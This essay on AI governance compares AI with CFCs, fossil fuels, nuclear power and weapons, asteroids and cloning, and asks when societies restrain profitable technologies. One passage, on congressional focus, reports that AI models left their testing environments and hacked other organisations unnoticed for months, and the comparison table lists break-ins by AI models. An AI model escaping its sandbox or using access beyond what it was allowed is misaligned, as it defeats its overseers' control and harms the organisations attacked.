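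The calculation also suggests a simpler explanation than Sears's, which is that leaders who do not believe in the danger have no reason to sign anything, with or without a rival. Sears allowed for this by including leaders' beliefs among the conditions, but that makes the theory hard to disprove, since rivalry, lobbying or disbelief could each explain a failure. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, consider the usual explanations for inaction on nuclear weapons and climate change too piecemeal, and instead examine how warnings of extinction depend on the idea that humanity's time may run out.

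National security concerns can also lead to measures that help everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a government that makes its AI companies block help with biological weapons. Even if it acts only to protect its own citizens, people in other countries become safer too. Similarly, if it makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies, the models also become harder for terrorists to steal. Uncontrollable AI would threaten the country that built it as well as its rivals, so even a purely selfish government has some reason to prevent it. Selfishness becomes more dangerous when a government believes that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that this belief could even tempt a country to attack a rival's data centres.

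### Who would hold the emergency powers?

Some scholars who accept that AI could be catastrophic still dislike the language of emergency. Hobson and Corry, responding to Sears, point out that nobody can ask humanity what it wants, so somebody powerful will end up speaking for it. They fear that in practice "existential security" would let a small security elite impose its own interests on weaker countries. Unlike the threat from an approaching army, the risk of extinction from technology could last forever, and so could the emergency measures. Their example is a 2019 paper in which Nick Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance as a way to stop people from using destructive technologies.

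The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models is a mild example of the problem. The government acted under national security law, and in early November it was still refusing to release information about its testing arrangements, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether officials were preventing a disaster, punishing a company they disliked or just being cautious.

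Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend treating AI as an ordinary risk where possible, much as governments treat medicines and aircraft. They examined 25 American texts and found that parts of the government already described AI differently. About 11% of the passages they labelled in a 2019 report by a national security commission concerned military matters, and 3% concerned regulation. The report also referred to China 696 times. The figures for Biden's 2023 order were about 2% for military matters and 20% for regulation. These percentages depend on how the researchers labelled each passage, but the difference is large. Biden's order also shows that a government can demand information from AI companies without naming an enemy.

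The most serious measures may require more than ordinary regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede that governments would probably have to treat AI as a security issue before they could register and control every system above a certain level of ability. Critics of emergency language therefore have to explain how a global halt could happen without such language, or argue that a halt is unnecessary. Supporters of a halt also have to explain who would enforce it and who could overrule the enforcers.

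### Did public opinion push governments to act?

Changes in public opinion do not match the timing of most of these measures. On YouGov's question, concern about extinction was about the same in April 2026 as in April 2023. In between, governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, set up their institutes and passed SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Opinion doesn't explain which states acted either. Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about extinction before September 2026, yet California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic legislatures and governors.

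Experts had more obvious influence. Sunak's government adopted the word "existential" in the same month that Hinton left Google and hundreds of scientists signed the extinction statement. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, then asked a group of academics for advice. The sponsor of SB 53, a less strict bill, drew on their report. ControlAI's experience also suggests that experts' signatures can persuade a politician who knows little about AI.

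By 2026, incidents had become at least as important. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) links new proposals from both parties to cases in which developers seemed to lose control of their models. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar wrote to the Speaker of the House asking for hearings because Anthropic's models had left their testing environments and hacked other organisations, and the company had failed to notice for months. The office described these cases as a possible "canary in the coal mine", using small accidents as evidence of a much larger danger.

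Coxon's resignation gave these efforts more publicity but did not start them. Sanders and Casar already had their bill, and Common Dreams reports that Sanders later quoted Coxon's warning in support of it. Reuters had reported the planned US–China dialogue on 21 July, seven weeks before Coxon resigned (Asia Times). The public alarm may have made it easier for both governments to announce an incident channel in September, but it cannot be the reason they agreed to talk.

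Public opinion may still matter indirectly. Politicians know that large majorities favour AI safety rules, so a legislator who sponsors one takes little risk with voters. That support makes a law easier to pass once an expert or an accident has put it on the agenda. It does much less to make a government start, because few voters will punish one that does nothing. Local voters did threaten to punish politicians over data centres, and some governors became more sceptical of the centres before the election.

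## When have societies restrained profitable or popular technologies?

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which earned companies billions of dollars. They tried to limit greenhouse gases, most of which come from fossil fuels, in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and largely failed. CFCs and fossil fuels were both profitable, so profit alone can't explain the difference.

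The table compares AI with six other hazards. It includes asteroids, which are not a technology, to show how governments treat a danger that nobody profits from. The entries are rough judgements about the period when governments were deciding what to do.

| Hazard | Profit at stake | Everyday use | Public attention | Available substitute | Visible harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | None | None | Low, with brief peaks | Not needed | Craters, a comet striking Jupiter | A mandate to search and a small budget |
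| Ozone-depleting chemicals (CFCs) | Billions of dollars | Spray cans, fridges, air conditioning | High in the US, lower in Europe | Easy for spray cans, in development for other uses | A hole in the ozone layer | Almost complete phase-out |
| Fossil fuels | Trillions of dollars | Transport, heating, electricity | High, but rarely the top issue | Poor in the 1990s, much better now | Heat, floods, air pollution | Weak limits, with global use still near its peak |
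| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year | Electricity | High after accidents | Coal and gas, later wind and solar | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Bans in some countries, high costs in others |
| Nuclear weapons | Small compared with their military value | None | High during crises | None that nuclear powers trust | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Limits on spread and numbers, no abolition |
| Human reproductive cloning | Small | None | Very high in 1997 | Fertility treatment, adoption | Deaths of cloned animals | Bans in dozens of countries, no confirmed birth |
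| Advanced AI | Very large | Chatbots, tools for work | Wide concern, low priority | Today's AI, for many uses | Break-ins by AI models, no mass deaths | Mostly duties to disclose and test |

### How CFCs lost their defenders

Manufacturers first used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators because the alternatives could catch fire or poison people. Spray cans later became their main use. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from the sun's ultraviolet light. Other scientists had already linked ozone loss to skin cancer.

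According to Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, an executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, then told the US Senate that the theory was "purely speculative", an argument much like the tobacco companies'. But American shoppers soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most spray cans. Sunstein thinks shoppers reacted so strongly because skin cancer is easy to picture and spray cans are easy to give up.

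Most European governments refused to follow. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a major producer. Then a 1985 paper reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. The next year, an assessment by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded that growing CFC use would cause large ozone losses.

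DuPont began to support international limits on CFCs in 1986. Sunstein considers its reasons unclear but suggests several: it had made progress on safe substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, and its reputation was at risk. American producers also expected to do better than foreign rivals in a market for substitutes. They needed a worldwide rule, because otherwise competitors could keep selling CFCs from countries that had not signed. The 1978 ban had helped bring about this support by giving American companies a reason to look for substitutes and leaving them with less to lose.

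President Reagan's officials disagreed about how far to go until White House economists compared the costs and benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made similar estimates for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | The US acts alone | Other countries join |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the US | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 1,352 | 3,554 |

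Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA expected more than five million deaths by 2165 without controls and about 200,000 with a 50% cut. Officials could doubt these numbers and still support the policy, because even if the EPA had overestimated the benefits of acting alone sixtyfold, they would still have exceeded the costs.

But if the United States had acted alone, it would mostly have delayed the damage. The world would still have lost 49% of its ozone by 2100, compared with 50% if no country had acted and 1.2% under the treaty. The United States therefore had good reason to act first and then press others to join.

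In September 1987, negotiators in Montreal agreed to cut CFCs by 50% by 1998, a compromise between the 95% cut that the United States wanted and the freeze that Europe preferred. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund that began with $400 million. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not comply. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs, and by then the chemical company ICI had also realized it could profit from substitutes.

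### Why Kyoto went differently

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Sunstein argues that American leaders rejected it because they expected it to cost the country far more than the country would gain. The United States could not do much about global warming alone, and China had no obligation to cut its emissions. American companies had no substitute ready for coal and oil, so they opposed the treaty.

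Britain, which had been cautious about limiting CFCs, was one of the strongest supporters of climate limits. This suggests that national interests explain countries' positions better than their general attitudes to the environment do. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) adds that cheap substitutes let rich countries pay poorer ones not to build CFC industries. With climate change, many of the likely victims are too poor to pay the large emitters to stop.

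The sociologist Reiner Grundmann disputes Sunstein's lesson about cost-benefit analysis in a reply titled *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012). The lawyer Daniel Magraw considers cost-benefit analysis unreliable and thinks Sunstein plays down how much the two problems differ. Shoppers also abandoned spray cans and Congress passed its first law on ozone about ten years before the White House study, so the estimates can't explain those changes. The study probably helped to settle an argument among officials, but by then public alarm and new products had made the decision much easier.

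### A danger with no industry behind it

Asteroids became a government concern mainly through scientists. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. Congress later asked NASA to study the danger, and in 1992 a group of astronomers proposed a network of telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but Congress did not fund it. NASA adopted a goal for finding asteroids only in 1998, after a comet had struck Jupiter.

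No company stood to lose from the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth, and one country could do most of the work without waiting for a treaty. Astronomers could also estimate how often impacts happen and check each new asteroid's path. By 2011 NASA had found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and had shown that none of the ones it had found would hit the Earth in the next century.

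In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but didn't provide enough money. In 2009 NASA was spending only about $4 million a year on the whole programme. By 2014 the budget had reached $40 million, partly because a meteor had exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people. NASA had still found fewer than half of the asteroids by the 2020 deadline. In 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed the asteroid's orbit.

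Asteroid monitoring needed little public involvement. In a 2018 Pew survey, 62% of Americans said it should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 13% for sending astronauts back to the Moon, but few people would vote on the issue. Efforts to reduce a danger that nobody profits from have no powerful opponents, but may also have few powerful supporters.

The AI safety institutes resemble the asteroid programme. Governments set them up quickly and fairly cheaply, and the institutes threatened no company's profits because they could not block a model. The asteroid programme is much weaker evidence that governments would stop companies from building a model.

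### Why fear limited nuclear power

Nuclear power kills few people for the energy it produces. The research site Our World in Data estimates that it causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Coal causes about 25, mostly through air pollution. Estimates of cancer deaths from Chernobyl vary, but even if the nuclear figure were ten times higher, coal would be about 80 times deadlier.

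People judged nuclear power mainly by what an accident might do, as Slovic's studies of dread would suggest. In 1964 opponents blocked a plant planned for Bodega Bay, California, near the San Andreas fault, and local campaigns later grew into a national movement. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl. After Fukushima in 2011, Germany decided to close its reactors, and it shut the last three in 2023.

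Safety rules made nuclear power expensive in the United States, although the country never banned it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold rise in construction costs to these rules. At first, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a steady fraction, because builders learned from experience. From about 1970, regulation and protest led companies to build fewer plants, so they learned less. Nuclear power therefore stayed expensive, and even fewer companies wanted to build it. Regulators also had reason to be strict, because people would blame them for an accident but give them little credit for cheap electricity.

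Economic problems, as well as fear, slowed the growth of nuclear power. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, high interest rates made large projects costly, and American utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. France faced the same oil crisis and built a large nuclear industry, so national politics mattered too.

Voters could reject nuclear power without giving up electricity, because other power stations made up the difference. But restraint can do more harm than good even when it is popular, and in this case the harm was less obvious than a power shortage. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that Germany's closures after Fukushima cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because burning more fossil fuel caused more deaths from air pollution.

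Restraint can also be hard to reverse. By 2026, many European politicians supported nuclear power again, but Nathrath, in *Nuclear legitimacy is back, but geopolitical fragmentation limits deployment*, argues that their support alone will not get reactors built. Countries building their first plants depend on suppliers that can finish projects reliably.

### How the bomb became entrenched

Nuclear weapons had much less public use than nuclear power but have proved much harder to give up. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026) attributes this partly to early disagreement. "Macrosecuritisation" means treating an issue as a security threat to humanity as a whole.

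After Hiroshima, leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

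By the time people widely recognised the danger, both countries had large arsenals, alliances that relied on them and military plans for using them. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do, but once the harm is clear, people depend on it and changing it is expensive.

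*A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) argues that countries struggle to agree on international rules at first because a technology's effects are uncertain and some countries have much more to gain than others. Agreement is easier in principle later, but by then governments and industries have organised themselves around the technology, so rules become stricter in form without changing much in substance. The Montreal Protocol is an exception. Governments agreed to cut CFCs by 50% and replaced that target with a complete phase-out three years later, because substitutes had made CFCs unusually easy to give up.

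Nuclear weapons also seem useful to the people who have them, because they may prevent major wars. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* argues that each generation enjoys that benefit and leaves most of the danger to later ones. If deterrence had a 0.5% chance of failing in any year, it would have about a 4% chance of failing during a president's eight years in office, but a 63% chance within 200 years. Every president could therefore think the weapons were worth keeping, even though deterrence would eventually fail.

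The public reacted to the threat of nuclear war much as it now reacts to the threat from AI. Many Americans thought a nuclear war might kill them, but few called it the country's most important problem. Howard Schuman and colleagues (1986) found that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, or as something they could do nothing about.

Nuclear weapons may also have become part of how some countries see themselves. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that disarmament threatens a nuclear power's self-image, so it stays attached to weapons that endanger its own survival. Self-image might help explain why Britain and France keep their arsenals, but its influence is hard to separate from fear of Russia.

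Some kinds of restraint were possible despite entrenchment. Most of the 30 or more countries that considered or started a nuclear weapons programme gave it up, and the number of warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. It is apparently easier to persuade a country not to build nuclear weapons than to give up all the ones it has.

Parts of AI are already becoming entrenched, as companies, armies and investors come to rely on it. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments that later decided to stop development would have to keep large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that makes AI more capable. People could keep using existing systems. But if someone had already built a catastrophically dangerous system, inspectors would also have to watch every small group of chips able to run it. Waiting for clearer evidence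 could therefore make a halt much harder to enforce.

### Does profit prevent restraint?

Three of the six historical cases fit the claim that profit prevents restraint. Fossil fuels are very profitable, and governments have barely limited them. Nobody profits from asteroids, and governments acted on the risk of an impact. Cloning offered little profit, and dozens of countries banned it.

The other three cases do not fit this pattern. CFCs earned billions, but governments phased them out. Some countries closed working nuclear power plants despite the large industry behind them. Nuclear weapons bring in relatively little commercial profit, but governments keep them for their military value. Six hand-picked cases can't show how often profit prevents restraint, but they do show that profit is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent it.

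Whether a society restrains a technology seems to depend more on what companies would lose without the product than on how much it earns. DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs to the same customers, while a coal company has little to sell without coal. The people who use the product also have to accept the limit. Germans still had electricity after the reactors closed, and Americans switched to deodorants without CFCs.

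Other cases in which societies seem to have passed up profit may not test the claim. AI Impacts estimates that cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has prevented most of the research. But the benefit would be spread across the world, and it isn't clear who could charge for it. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty about who gains the biggest reason to doubt that people in its cases resisted a strong temptation.

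AI companies can charge for much of the value they create, so the history of useful technologies that nobody could profit from is too optimistic a guide to whether societies will restrain AI.

### Counting technologies that people held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists technologies that she thinks safety or ethical concerns have slowed, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research. For example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria for about three decades, while the infection killed around 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace uses the list to dispute the common assumption that a valuable technology will arrive whatever anyone does.

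Countries avoided cloning with little coordination. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many governments separately passed bans. Grace points out that countries have also held back from genetically modifying people, although doing so might make them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

Scientists have sometimes restrained their own research. In the 1970s they paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules, which required the strictest containment for the riskiest work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that research continued for decades without a documented harm to public health. But the pause was short and the biotechnology industry hardly existed yet, whereas AI companies already had products to sell when campaigners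 asked them for a six-month halt in 2023.

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies being delayed, restrained or abandoned, and says that many need much more investigation. The cases include nuclear-powered aircraft and the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

A list like this could miss cases, because most inventions that were never built are forgotten and governments may keep abandoned weapons secret. It could also wrongly include ideas that people dropped simply because they were expensive or did not work. Early electric cars are a doubtful example, because some historians think buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but batteries were also poor. History News Network's *Can the Nuclear Genie Be Put Back In the Bottle?* argues that people nearly always abandon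 old technologies and only rarely restrain them by force.

The number of successful cases also means little without the number of attempts. 160 successes in 200 attempts would mean that restraint usually worked, but 160 in 20,000 would mean that it almost always failed. Grace and Maas were looking for examples of restraint, so their lists can show that it is possible but not how likely it is.

The value that societies give up by restraining a technology is hard to estimate, even in well-studied cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts it at $1 billion to $10 billion a year for nuclear power, while the group's other account says it was sometimes tens of billions a year. Such estimates are largely guesswork for a technology that nobody has built.

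Grace also argues that a superintelligence that killed its makers would be worthless to them, so nobody who expected that result would have a commercial reason to build it. The people tempted to build one think their own system will be safe, or expect to profit before anything goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark, who earn five times as much on each rung until someone reaches the top and it explodes.

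### Which case is AI most like?

AI is most like fossil fuels in how much profit a limit would threaten. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so a strict limit would threaten them more than the loss of CFCs threatened DuPont. Google is less exposed because it has other large businesses. But a limit on future models would let companies keep selling their current ones, whereas a limit on coal reduces sales of an existing product.

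How AI compares with earlier technologies in everyday use depends on what a government wants to restrict. Chatbots probably fall between CFCs and fossil fuels, because many people use them but don't need them for necessities such as heating. Superintelligence has no users yet, which makes it more like human cloning. But companies may reach superintelligence by improving products that people already pay for, whereas fertility clinics could improve their ordinary treatments without cloning babies.

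Public attention to AI extinction most resembles attention to nuclear war, which many people feared but few ranked above the economy. Data centres are more like nuclear power stations, because local opponents can block a particular building. Blocking buildings may not slow the most dangerous research much. AI Impacts notes that companies may be able to develop dangerous AI without releasing it widely.

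For ordinary users, today's AI could be a substitute for more powerful AI, much as coal and gas replaced nuclear power in Germany. A government that wants superintelligence for military advantage is closer to a nuclear-armed state. It will not settle for today's AI if it expects its rival to build something better.

AI most resembles asteroids in visible harm, because neither has caused a human catastrophe. However, the break-ins by AI models are more disputed as a warning than the comet was. CFCs measurably damaged the ozone layer long before most of the harm to people would have occurred. No comparable measurement shows how close AI is to causing extinction.

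Governments' response to AI so far looks most like their response to fossil fuels in the 1990s, when they had acknowledged the danger but agreed few limits. They could still phase out dangerous AI, as they did CFCs, if companies found a safer kind that was almost as profitable.

All of these comparisons fail in an important way, because partial restraint might not be enough for AI. Cutting CFC emissions by 95% removed most of the danger because each tonne did a little damage. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world, so restraint as successful as that on nuclear power could still be inadequate. Inspectors would also find it harder to tell what a data centre is doing than to notice someone building a nuclear power station.

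There may also be less time to restrain AI. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Rowland and Molina's paper, and governments could strengthen the treaty as they learned more. The same interval after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would end in 2035. Governments wrote stricter rules after Chernobyl, but if AI caused extinction, nobody would be left to do the same.
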